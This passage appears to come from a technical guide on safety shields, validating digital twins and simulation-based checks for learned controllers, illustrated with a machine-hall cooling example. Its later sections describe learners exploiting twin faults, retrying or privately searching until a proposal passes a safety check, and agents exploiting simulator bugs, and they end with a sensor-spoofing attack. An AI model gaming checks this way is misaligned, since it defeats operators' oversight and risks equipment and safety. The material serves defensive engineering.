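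The conflict disappears when the limit is exactly zero. A classical shield, which allows only actions that keep the chance of harm as low as possible, then never blocks a safe policy. But with a looser limit, the same shield can be extremely restrictive. Heck and colleagues measured this on two drone-delivery tasks, a slippery corridor with a pit, and a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out. They compared the classical shield with two new shields that learn which risky choices they can allow together without exceeding the limit. The offline shield learns this from logs, and the online shield learns it while the agent runs. The table gives the share of actions that each shield allowed when the limit on the probability of harm was 20%.

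| Task and agent | Risk with no shield | Classical | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 12.5% | 2.0% | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| Battery, greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | 53.8% | 65.6% |
| Large drone task, greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Battery, cautious | 6.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Large drone task, cautious | 1.6% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.0% |

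The greedy agent in the corridor already met the limit without any shield, but the classical shield blocked 98% of its actions. The new shields allowed nearly all of them, but this advantage depends on the limit. With a limit of 5%, they too allowed only 2% of the actions.

In the last two rows, even the classical shield blocked few actions because the agents had learned to prefer safe choices. But the classical shield allowed a cautious agent only 55% of its actions in the small drone task and 2% in the corridor.

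The online shield blocks each new risky choice the first time and can allow it from the next run onwards. Heck and colleagues show that this delay is necessary, because allowing the choice within the same run would break the safety guarantee. They report the number of interventions, not the reward lost, and blocking an action loses no reward if its replacement is equally good.

Another way to block fewer actions is to choose at random between a risky action and a safe one. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a task with a limit of 0.5 on expected cost, in which the best permitted policy takes a risky action half the time. A classical shield never allows that action. PROSH instead chooses randomly between the learner's proposal and the safest known action, with probabilities set so that the expected cost fits the remaining budget. If the proposal has an expected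 cost of 0.8, the safest action has an expected cost of 0.2 and the budget is 0.5, each gets a probability of one half. This method suits only operators who care about the average cost, and its guarantee depends on how accurately the program has learned the costs.

### Almost no failures and almost no work

A shield can also block every available action. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call a run "stuck" when this happens and count it separately from a failure. They studied controllers that have to infer the system's true state from unreliable readings. Their shields estimate how likely each possible state is and allow an action only if the probability that it is acceptable reaches a pass mark.

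The simplest shield uses only the latest reading. A second also uses past readings and actions, with a single best estimate of how often the sensor errs. A worst-case version allows an action only if it passes under every error rate consistent with the calibration data. For larger problems, another version reduces computation by testing only a sample of these rates. Each row below covers 200 simulated runs.

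| Task | Shield | Pass mark | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Latest reading | 0.95 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Obstacle | History, best estimate | 0.95 | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Obstacle | History, worst case | 0.95 | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Refuel | History, sampled | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuel | Latest reading | 0.90 | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Refuel | Latest reading | 0.50 | 3% | 0% | 97% |
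| CartPole | Latest reading | 0.85 | 1.5% | 0% | 98.5% |

In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with dangerous cells. When Scarbro and Mangal chose the sensor errors to cause as many failures as possible, 2% of runs with the latest-reading shield failed and 98% got stuck, much the same as before. No run finished, although this shield is the best for this task when judged by failures alone.

The two latest-reading rows for Refuel, where the robot must also avoid running out of fuel, differ only in the pass mark. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.50 increased failures from none to six and completed runs from five to 194. The 200 runs without a failure at the stricter mark are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. The comparison includes no unshielded runs, so it does not show how many failures the lower mark still prevented.

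The shield had almost no downside in CartPole, a task about balancing a pole on a moving cart. CartPole has 82 possible readings for 82 states, so one reading nearly identifies the state. Obstacle has three readings for 50 states, and an action that is safe in one state may be dangerous in another with the same reading. An operator whose readings each cover many states may gain more from a better sensor than from a different pass mark.

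The formal guarantee was again far weaker than the measured result. If an acceptable action always keeps the system safe for one more step, a pass mark β guarantees safety over *H* steps with probability at least β<sup>*H*</sup>. For the worst-case shield in Obstacle, this guarantee was 0.95<sup>25</sup>, or about 28%, while 94% of the runs avoided failure. Guaranteeing 95% safety over 25 steps would need a pass mark of about 0.998, but a pass mark of 0.95 already left four in five runs stuck.

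### Shields that adapt to new data

A shield can start strict and relax as data arrive. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that is given the possible changes of state but has to estimate their probabilities. It normally allows an action if the system can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. Every 1,000 training episodes, the program updates the probability estimates and recalculates the shield.

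At first there are no data, so nearly everything looks unsafe and the learner adjusts to a very strict shield. The first update abruptly changes which actions are permitted. In three of the five simulated tasks, the reward dropped at that point and recovered as the learner adapted to the new shield. An operator who saw only the drop might wrongly conclude that the update had failed and reverse it.

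Brorholt and colleagues found no update interval that worked best in every task. In one task, where an ant has to walk around a predator, updating every 500 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward from 5.3 to −10.5 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 11.0%. In another task, with holes to avoid and several goals, the shorter interval raised the reward from 57 to 85.

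They also varied how far ahead the shield looked. This matters because a short lookahead is the obvious way to keep a worst-case margin small. In one task, the learner could take a safe road or a more rewarding road with a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. At 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and the reward fell from 9.6 to 5.1. In a task near a gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

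These results depended on letting the learner bypass the shield, which a strict simulated check would forbid. On 5% of steps, the learner picked at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. When Brorholt and colleagues limited these random choices to permitted actions, the learner generally stopped exploring once the shield allowed one route, and in two tasks it missed better routes.

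### What to log

Brorholt and colleagues tracked safety violations, reward, use of the shield's fallback rule and the error in the estimated probabilities. An operator can log the first three in the same way. The fourth requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows for a real plant, so the fidelity gap on executed actions has to take its place. In the machine hall, the following additions to the log would show what the pass mark costs:

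- The pass mark, the margin and the versions of the twin and the learner behind each decision. With these, an engineer can tell whether a fall in savings began with an update.
- The distance between each refused prediction and the pass mark. If most refusals miss by 0.2 °C, a slightly more accurate twin could release many of them.
- The refusal rate under different conditions, such as quiet nights and hot afternoons. An overall rate of 10% can hide conditions in which the check refuses everything.
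- The longest unbroken series of refusals, which is the hall's equivalent of a stuck run.
- The energy that each refused action would have saved, according to the twin, compared with the action that ran. The total overstates the avoidable loss, because some refusals are correct.
- A regular comparison of the predictions and temperatures already in the log. Peaks above 27 °C reveal false acceptances. If peaks near the pass mark are always well below their predictions, the margin is probably too wide.
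- The results of an audit of refused actions. An engineer can rerun a random sample in a slower, more detailed simulator. If 40 out of 50 prove safe there and the check refused 400 actions that month, about 320 refusals were false, with a 95% range of roughly 265 to 360. That range does not cover errors that the two simulators share.

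## Testing whether the twin is faithful enough

The pass mark in the machine hall relied on the assumption that the twin's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. An engineer can estimate both figures from the log, but only for actions already taken in the hall. The hall has run at one fan speed for years, but the check has to evaluate other speeds.

### Why a twin can match every record and still be wrong

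Suppose two engineers each build a twin of the hall. Both twins calculate the air temperature from the airflow *v*, which is 10 at the old fan setting:

twin A: temperature = 18 + 50/*v*

twin B: temperature = 21 + 20/*v*

In twin B, warm air leaking back adds 3 °C at any fan speed. At the old setting, both twins predict 23 °C, matching the sensors. At half the airflow, twin A predicts 28 °C and twin B predicts 25 °C. With a limit of 27 °C, the lower speed fails a check that uses twin A and passes one that uses twin B. More readings at the old setting cannot show which twin is right, because both predict the same temperature there.

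A simulated check therefore needs a twin that predicts the effects of actions. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) call such a twin interventionally correct. For every starting state and sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes must have the same probabilities as the outcomes the real system would produce under those actions. The twin does not have to predict each run exactly, since the real system may behave randomly.

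### Hidden causes in the records

Records that cover many actions can still mislead, because people choose actions for reasons that the records may leave out. Cornish and colleagues give the example of a fleet of cars in which hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends a car with old pads into a skid. Drivers with old pads know this and avoid braking hard. The records do not include the age of the pads, so hard braking appears to work for every car. A twin that is right only for new pads therefore matches the records, while a twin that is also right for old pads looks inaccurate.

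The same could happen in the machine hall if operators had once set the fans by hand. Suppose that in 700 of 1,000 similar hours they ran a portable cooler without logging it, and used a low fan speed only in those hours. The air peaked at 25 °C, but would have reached 29 °C at the low speed in the other 300 hours. A twin that always predicts 25 °C for the low speed matches every low-speed record, and would approve that speed even when the cooler is off. A correct twin would predict 25 °C in 70% of its runs and 29 °C in 30%, so its average of 26.2 °C would look 1.2 °C too high compared with the log.

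Statisticians call the cooler an unmeasured confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the choice of action and the result. Cornish and colleagues apply a standard theorem to show that even an unlimited number of such records cannot prove a twin correct. The log doesn't show how the low speed would have affected the temperature in the 300 hours without the cooler, so halls that respond quite differently to that speed could have produced the same log.

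An engineer can get around this by assuming no unmeasured confounding. The assumption holds if whoever chose the actions used only recorded information, plus perhaps a random draw unrelated to the system. It rarely holds when doctors or drivers chose the actions. A learner's own log can satisfy it if the log stores everything the learner and the check used. However, an operator who notices something unusual and overrides the learner can reintroduce confounding. The log must also contain the actions in question, so the assumption cannot help to choose between twins A and B.

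### Using records to prove a twin wrong

Without that assumption, records can still rule some twins out. The method goes back to the economist Charles Manski, who in 1990 filled in the unseen results with the worst and best possible values. In the hall, suppose the peak must lie between 20 and 35 °C whatever the fans do. The average peak at the low speed, over all 1,000 hours, is then

at least 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 20 = 23.5 °C,

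at most 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 35 = 28 °C.

The test shows that a twin with an average prediction of 29 °C is wrong, whatever the hidden factors are. A twin that predicts 26.2 °C rightly passes, but so does the faulty one that always predicts 25 °C, so passing never shows that a twin is right.

The distance between the bounds is

(highest possible value − lowest possible value) × (1 − share of records with the action).

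Here the bounds are 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 °C apart. If the operators had used the low speed in only 10% of the hours, the bounds would be 13.5 °C apart and almost any twin would pass the test. For an action nobody has ever taken, the bounds are the full 15 °C apart.

Long sequences of actions are hard to test because few records match them from start to finish. Cornish and colleagues extended Manski's method so that a test can select cases by their readings along the way. The extended method follows each record while its actions match the sequence under test, and uses worst-case values after they diverge. A long sequence may be rare overall but common among cases with particular readings, and selecting those cases narrows the bounds.

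The averages also contain sampling error. For *n* independent records, the method widens each bound by

(highest − lowest) × √(ln(2/α) / 2*n*),

where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 records, a range of 15 °C and α = 0.05, this comes to 0.64 °C. An engineer who runs many tests at once needs a stricter α for each of them. With 1,442 tests, the allowance can rise to 1.1 °C.

### A test on intensive-care records

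Cornish and colleagues ran that many tests on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared the simulator with hospital records of 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over the first four hours of intensive care. Each hour's action was one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure.

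They used 583 patients to decide what to test and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. Each test checked whether the simulator's average for one quantity was below the lower bound or above the upper one, for a given sequence of doses and a group of patients defined by sex, age and earlier readings. After 26,115 simulated runs, the simulator failed 85 of the 1,442 tests, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarms among them. The table compares some of the results with those from Manski's original bounds.

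| Quantity | Failed tests, new bounds | Failed tests, original bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Heart rate | 0 of 162 | 0 of 46 |
| Breathing rate | 0 of 172 | 0 of 46 |
| All quantities | 85 of 1,442 | 22 of 690 |

Where the simulator failed, its chloride and skin temperature were consistently too low, and its sodium and glucose too high. A developer can act on this result, and a user can stop relying on those outputs. The test found no failures for heart rate or breathing rate, but this does not mean that the simulator gets them right, since the bounds may have been too far apart to expose an error.

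Some of the 85 failures may come from wrong starting values rather than errors in the simulated physiology. Pulse accepted a patient's own heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate at the start of a run, but set the other changing quantities to default values, and 83 of the failures concerned those quantities. A twin that takes in more live readings could avoid the failures caused by wrong starting values.

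Comparing the simulator directly with the records would have led to different conclusions. In one case, the simulator's bicarbonate level was close to the recorded average, yet the test proved the simulator wrong. In another, the two values were further apart, but the test did not prove it wrong.

*A digital twin should make a risky claim* (De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues, Nature Physics, 2026) argues that this kind of test should be part of what the term means. It says a digital twin should be a model that scientists can update, test against interventions and show to fail. A prediction that the air will peak between 24 and 25 °C tomorrow at an airflow of 8 could fail within a day. A prediction that the hall will stay between 20 and 35 °C would not meet the paper's standard, because it cannot fail.

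### Fitting the simulator to the real system

Once engineers know that a simulator is wrong, they can calibrate it by adjusting its parameters. *Atlas* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2022), an influential early design for mobile networks, divides network resources among services.

They first compared a standard network simulator with a small real network with one smartphone. Average ping delay was almost identical, at 34 and 34.6 milliseconds. But the real network's uplink was 11.8% slower, its packet error rates were more than twice as high, and the delay in the test application was 25.2% longer. Comparing only ping delays would have missed these differences. The gap grew with traffic and varied with how the network divided its resources.

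Atlas then works in three stages. The first adjusts the simulator's parameters *x*, such as transmission power, to solve

minimise KL[*D*<sub>real</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>sim</sub>(*x*)] subject to ‖*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>‖ ≤ *H*.

*D*<sub>real</sub> and *D*<sub>sim</sub> are the measured and simulated results, such as delays. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The limit *H* keeps the parameters close to their original values *x*<sub>0</sub>. Without it, the program might match the delays using physically absurd values, such as every link running at ten times its specified speed.

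The second stage trains a policy in the adjusted simulator. In the third, the policy runs on the real network and the program learns only the remaining gap:

real quality of an action ≈ simulated quality + learned gap.

The gap between the twin and the real system is usually simpler than the full relation between actions and results, so the learner needs fewer real trials to learn it. Its estimate of the gap is less certain for actions unlike those it has already tried, and it chooses cautiously where the uncertainty is large. Liu and colleagues reduced regret during online learning by 63.9% for resource use and 85.7% for service quality compared with the best existing methods. These totals do not show whether the worst moments also became milder.

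Atlas adjusts its simulator before online learning begins. Newer twins, such as OpenTwin, keep adjusting while the system runs. This lets them follow gradual changes, such as those a clogging air filter would cause in the machine hall.

However, continual updating uses results only from actions that the system takes. At the old fan setting, twins A and B both show no error. A margin based on recent errors, like OpenTwin's, would therefore be narrowest when the learner first proposes a much lower speed. A better margin for a new action would be based on the twin's errors for similar actions, and would be wider if the system had not tried any.

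### How well video simulators predict real robots

Nobody can write adequate equations for some systems. A robot that packs lunch bags, for example, has to deal with soft cloth, slippery fruit and changing light. Developers have begun to simulate such robots with video models, which take a camera image and the robot's next movements and generate the images that should follow. The policy uses those images to choose its next movements, which are fed back into the video model.

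In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind with more than 1,600 real trials. They compared eight versions of a robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator, an adapted version of the video model Veo 2, ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and people judged the generated videos.

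They also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, small or large soft toys, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. This correlation could be due to chance because they compared so few kinds of change.

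*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a faster video model and longer runs of 30 seconds. It started 4,186 simulated runs from the opening images of real trials in RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies. A language model scored each run from 0 to 5, so that a robot could get partial credit if the video went wrong halfway, for example because an object vanished. Across eight policies, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.989. Agreement between the simulated and real rankings was 0.970, and fell to 0.922 when runs were scored only as success or failure.

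They then edited the opening images to show places such as a spacecraft cabin, a mine and a disaster site. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena's real scores, but those came from the ordinary scenes, because nobody had tested the robots in the new settings. A simulator that ignored the new surroundings would also produce scores that correlate with RoboArena's, so the result is weak evidence of how the policies would perform there.

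A third study, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reached 0.983 with six policies and 90 sessions for each. Its video model received the opening image and the policy's full sequence of actions for each session. The policy did not have to react to the generated images, which makes the task easier. No such sequence exists when checking a policy in a situation where it has never run.

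Tu and colleagues also found that existing video models predict failed runs less accurately than successful ones. Most training data show robots succeeding, so they contain few examples of dropped or missed objects. A safety check has to recognise failures, so this is a serious weakness. To reduce it, the researchers trained their model further on deliberately altered actions, such as a gripper that closes too late, and rewarded it for producing videos that followed the action and looked physically plausible.

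### Why a correct ranking does not make an action safe

A developer who wants to pick the best of eight policies can make good use of these simulators. An operator who must decide whether one action is safe needs more. Suppose four policies for the machine hall overheat it at the following rates:

| Policy | Overheating in the twin | Overheating in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
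| 3 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 8% |

The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, but every rate in the twin is ten times too low. If the operator allows overheating in at most 1% of runs, the check accepts all four policies, but only the first actually meets that limit.

A twin can predict the failure rate correctly and still be wrong about individual actions. Suppose a policy fails in five of 100 situations, and the twin also predicts five failures, but in five other situations. The predicted rate is right, but a check on each action would accept all five dangerous ones and refuse five safe ones.

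Testing only a few policies also leaves the correlation uncertain. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.983 over six policies is compatible with a true value from about 0.85 to 0.998. The policies in such studies also differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank than two successive versions from the same learner. Finally, the scores measure only whether the robot completed its task, so a robot that picked up the right block but hurt somebody's hand on the way would still count as successful.

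Video simulators can still help to find dangers. Choromanski and colleagues generated hazardous scenes and looked for harmful behaviour. In one, a robot told to quickly grab a block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors on its keyboard. Both behaviours also occurred when they rebuilt the scenes with real props. A simulated accident therefore justifies a careful real test, but a simulated run without one is much weaker evidence about safety, especially from a model that sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere.

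### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Simulated success rates become more useful when testers measure how far off they are. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by repeating a random sample of the simulated trials on the real robot, with the same objects in the same positions. The estimate is

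average of all simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials, and testers repeat 100 of them for real. In nine of those 100, the simulated trial succeeded and the real one failed, and in one the reverse happened. The correction is −8 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 72%.

The 100 real trials alone would give an estimate with a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with about 3.3 points for the combined estimate. Real results vary a lot because some situations are harder than others, but the differences within pairs vary less when the simulator usually gets the same result. The uncertainty in the simulated average is small because it is easy to run many simulated trials.

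Using simulation, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials to get similarly tight bounds on a policy's performance. The bounds remain valid if the simulator is poor, but the saving disappears. In one of their examples, the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help.

The method estimates an average over the situations the testers sampled from. It doesn't show that any single action is safe, and it is little help with rare accidents. If 100 pairs show no disagreement, the twin could still be wrong in up to 3% of situations, which is too many for an operator who allows overheating in only 1% of runs.

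### A test procedure for the machine hall

The following steps put the cheapest tests first.

1. **Choose the quantities.** The twin must predict whatever the pass mark uses, which here is the peak temperature at the machines, and not just the hourly average. Energy use matters as well, since an error there makes the learner propose the wrong speeds. The engineer should write down the largest acceptable error for each quantity before seeing any results, for example an average error within 0.2 °C and a standard deviation of at most 0.5 °C. For policies that run for days, the test also has to cover whole days, because one-step errors can build up.

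2. **Try to prove the twin wrong with existing records.** This costs no real trials. The engineer starts the twin from recorded states, applies the recorded actions, and compares the results separately for hot and mild days and for high and low loads. If people chose some of the actions, the causal bounds guard against hidden factors. A failure at this stage sends the twin back for calibration. The engineer should calibrate on some of the records and test on the rest.

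3. **Choose actions on which plausible twins disagree.** Another month at the old setting would reveal nothing about twins A and B. At an airflow of 8, they predict 24.25 and 23.5 °C. Both values are well below the limit, so a trial there carries little risk by either account. The engineer then lowers the airflow in small steps and continues only while the measurements match the surviving twin. Even at an airflow of 6, the higher of the two predictions is 26.3 °C. The trials should include the speeds that the learner is likely to propose and, once milder conditions have gone well, the hottest weather in which it will use them.

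4. **Decide how many real trials to run.** The number depends on what the engineer wants to know. If single measurements differ from a correct twin by about 0.5 °C, four trials at an airflow of 8 are usually enough to tell twin A from twin B. Estimating the average error to within 0.2 °C takes about 25 trials, and to within 0.1 °C about 100. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted actions overheat the hall, the engineer needs 59 accepted actions in a row without overheating. For 1%, the number is 299. Ten consecutive hours on one hot afternoon count for less than ten independent trials, so the engineer should spread them over different days.

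5. **Limit the approval to the tested range.** If the trials covered airflows from 6 to 10 and loads up to 65%, the twin may judge proposals within those limits. Outside them, the check should use a wider margin or the fallback until there are new trials.

6. **Repeat the test when something changes.** Cornish and colleagues warn that their results can mislead if the real system changes after the test. New fans, a new layout of machines or different motor software therefore call for new real trials. After an update to the twin alone, the engineer can first rerun the stored trials in the new version, which takes only computing time. Errors in the daily log that exceed the limits from step 1 should also trigger a new test. The log cannot reveal changes at speeds that the hall no longer uses, so the engineer should schedule a few trials at those speeds as well, for instance once a season.

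## When the learner or an attacker exploits errors in the twin

A twin can pass all these tests and still be wrong about the actions a learner proposes. An engineer tests the twin on a sample of actions, but a learner tries many actions in the twin and proposes those with the best predicted results. Some of those predictions look good only because the twin is wrong.

Suppose the machine hall has 100 combinations of fan speed and water temperature. The twin is exact for 99 of them. For the last, which uses very little power, it predicts a temperature 3 °C too low. Its average error is only 0.03 °C, and an engineer who tests ten combinations at random has a 90% chance of missing the fault. A learner that tries all 100 in the twin will find the faulty combination, which seems to keep the hall cool while using very little power, and may propose it every hour.

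A controller can exploit a simulator's faults, which makes its predicted performance too high. Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2023) call this simulation-optimisation bias in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*.

### How much the twin overrates the best-looking candidate

Even a small fault can cause the bias. Suppose a learner compares *N* equally good candidates, and the twin's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. The candidate with the best prediction is then the one with the most favourable error.

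If Φ(*x*) is the probability that one error is below *x* standard deviations, the probability that all *N* are below it is Φ(*x*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With φ(*x*) as the height of the bell curve, the average of the largest error, in standard deviations, is

*m<sub>N</sub>* = ∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> d*x*.

The twin overrates the winner by *s* × *m<sub>N</sub>* on average.

| Candidates compared | Average overrating | In the hall, with *s* = 0.5 °C |
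|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 °C |
| 10 | 1.5*s* | 0.8 °C |
| 100 | 2.5*s* | 1.3 °C |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* | 1.6 °C |

The pass mark of 26.5 °C leaves a half-degree margin, which is less than the average error for the best of ten. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name that *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to Smith and Winkler (2006).

Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the overrating. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives it as *s* × √(1 − λ) × *m<sub>N</sub>*, where λ is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from real differences. If half of the variation is real, the twin overrates the candidate it ranks best of 100 by 1.8*s*. That candidate is also 1.8*s* better than average, so the search was worthwhile, but the operator should expect it to perform worse than predicted.

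Errors that do not follow a bell curve can make the effect much larger. A twin may be almost exact for most actions and badly wrong for a few, as in the example of the 100 combinations. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) lists the worst cases for several kinds of error. For 100 independent errors with the same distribution, the twin can overrate the winner by an average of up to 99/√199 (about 7.0) standard deviations.

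### Retries and shared errors

A learner that makes a new proposal after each refusal is also selecting for favourable errors, one candidate at a time. Suppose every setting it proposes would take the hall to 27.5 °C. With a pass mark of 26.5 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, each proposal has a 2.3% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals passes is

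1 − (1 − 0.023)<sup>*k*</sup>,

which is 21% for ten proposals and 90% for 100. The learner does not have to be designed to get around the check. It only has to keep proposing until something passes.

The result changes if the errors are correlated, for instance because the twin uses the same faulty fan curve for every low speed. An error common to all candidates shifts their predictions equally, so it does not affect which one is selected. With a correlation of ρ between errors that average zero, selection adds only *s* × √(1 − ρ) × *m<sub>N</sub>*. For the best of 100 and a correlation of 0.75, that is 1.25*s* instead of 2.5*s*. However, if the twin predicts 2 °C too low for every low speed, the first proposal can already be a false acceptance, and a limit on retries does not prevent this.

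Some of the random error comes from the evaluation itself, and testing every candidate on the same cases reduces it. Viakhirev and colleagues chose the best of eight language-model configurations using a total of 64 test questions. On one benchmark, the winner's score was 18.9 percentage points too high when each configuration answered its own eight questions, but 3.1 points too high when all eight answered the same 64. Roughly half of that sixfold improvement would be expected just from giving each configuration more questions. The equivalent in the hall is to simulate all candidates with the same sequences of load and weather.

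### Policies that exploited simulator faults

Learners have long found faults that their designers missed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which two teams of programs played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to surf on boxes to get past the hiders' forts, and the programs kept finding new bugs after the designers fixed an earlier one.

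*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot. Singh trained three new versions of the network on about 160 seconds of recorded walking, which included no falls, then trained a walking policy inside each. These policies earned rewards of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in simulation, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the published version. Singh then ran all four policies in a separate physics model that stood in for the robot. The three with the higher predicted rewards fell in all 80 episodes, while the other fell in 10%.

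The new simulators were trained on data with no falls and predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes. The failed policies also reached situations 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those reached by a policy known to walk. The rewards are not strictly comparable, because the published simulator subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions and the new ones did not. But the falls show that a high predicted reward can be a poor guide to real performance when the simulator's training data contains no failures.

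Singh also adjusted the published simulator using data from the physics model. All 18 adjusted copies predicted one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, yet 13 produced policies that failed. The learner may have exploited errors in those copies, but the adjustment may also have increased the uncertainty penalty and made walking less rewarding. Either way, an operator should not approve an update to a twin just because its short-term predictions have improved.

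The same bias affects evaluations outside robotics. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, in a setting where no policy can do better than random assignment. The usual method, which uses a predictive model to evaluate the chosen policy, still estimated employment gains of around 60%. The method would therefore show a large gain even if real assignment programmes failed, though the simulation is not evidence that they do.

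*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that unless a model ranks all policies exactly as the real system does, it must put some pair in the wrong order, even among policies close to the best. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which all policies are equally good. The theorem does not show that a learner will find such a pair, or that the mistake will do much harm. A second result limits the harm, but the limit, like the worst-case margins for the pass mark, is useful only over short horizons.

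*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with only small differences between predicted and actual rewards in a task that involved swinging up a jointed pendulum. Predicting only a short way ahead may explain this. The controller also made a new plan after every step, so it could correct mistakes early. However, the test covered three training runs of one task, and replanning cannot undo an irreversible action.

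### Making errors harder to exploit

Limiting retries lowers the risk of passing an unsafe setting and wastes little energy. If the learner gets three proposals an hour instead of 100, the chance that one of its unsafe settings passes falls from 90% to 7%. However, the twin also rejects some good settings on every attempt. A setting with a true peak of 26.5 °C passes half the time, so a learner that proposes only such settings fails all three attempts in one hour out of eight. The hall then stays on the old setting and wastes 3 kWh. Alternatively, the operator can allow ten proposals and lower the pass mark to about 26.1 °C, which keeps the total risk at 2.3%.

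A retry limit works only if the check counts every candidate the learner tries in the twin. If the learner can search the same twin privately, the one proposal it submits may be the best of 1,000. The check should therefore use a second model that the learner cannot query.

If a proposal must pass in both models and their errors are independent, an unsafe setting has a 0.05% chance of passing per try, or 5% over 100 tries. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, those chances rise to about 1.3% and 74%. Two models built from the same records and equations therefore provide little protection. A second model also blocks more good actions. A setting with a true peak of 26.0 °C passes one model 84% of the time but two independent ones only 71%. The operator also has to build the second model, maintain it and wait for its result.

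*Fresh evaluation data* reduces the overrating that comes from using the same data to choose a policy and to judge it. Bastani and colleagues describe splitting the data into four separate sets: two for training the models, one for choosing the policy and one for evaluating it. If the sets are equal in size, each has a quarter of the data, which roughly doubles the random error. They also show that this separation does not remove a bias that both models share. Evaluation data also gradually stops being fresh if the operator keeps using it to choose among new candidates.

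New results from the real system can correct shared errors. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a program learned to play a team battle game inside a learned simulator. The researchers repeatedly retrained the simulator on the program's latest real games, and a candidate policy became the new reference policy only if it won real games with fresh random starts. The final policy won 70.2% of its real games when playing for one of the two teams. Losing a game does little harm, but the method is harder to use where a failed trial damages equipment.

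In a running plant, the operator can compare predictions with outcomes for accepted actions. If the learner submits the best of ten equally good candidates, the hall should run about 0.8 °C warmer than predicted. After 25 such hours, the uncertainty in the average error is about 0.1 °C, so the bias would be obvious. The average should exclude hours on the fallback, which would hide the bias. The comparison comes too late to prevent the first accident, and it requires readings the operator can trust.

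A check can also look for predictions that depend on a numerical fault. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) traced one robot's failed run to a jump in the speed of a can it had correctly placed in a basket. The can went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single simulation step and flew out. The paper's audit tool reruns such episodes with one simulation parameter changed. An operator could rerun accepted actions this way and refuse any that pass only at one exact parameter value, but each rerun adds time.

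### Attacks on the twin and its data

An attacker can create errors deliberately. Suppose the air in the hall is at 26 °C but an attacker makes the sensor report 24 °C. Even if the twin models the hall's physics perfectly, it starts from the false reading, so it predicts a peak of 26 °C for a fan speed that will take the hall to 28 °C.

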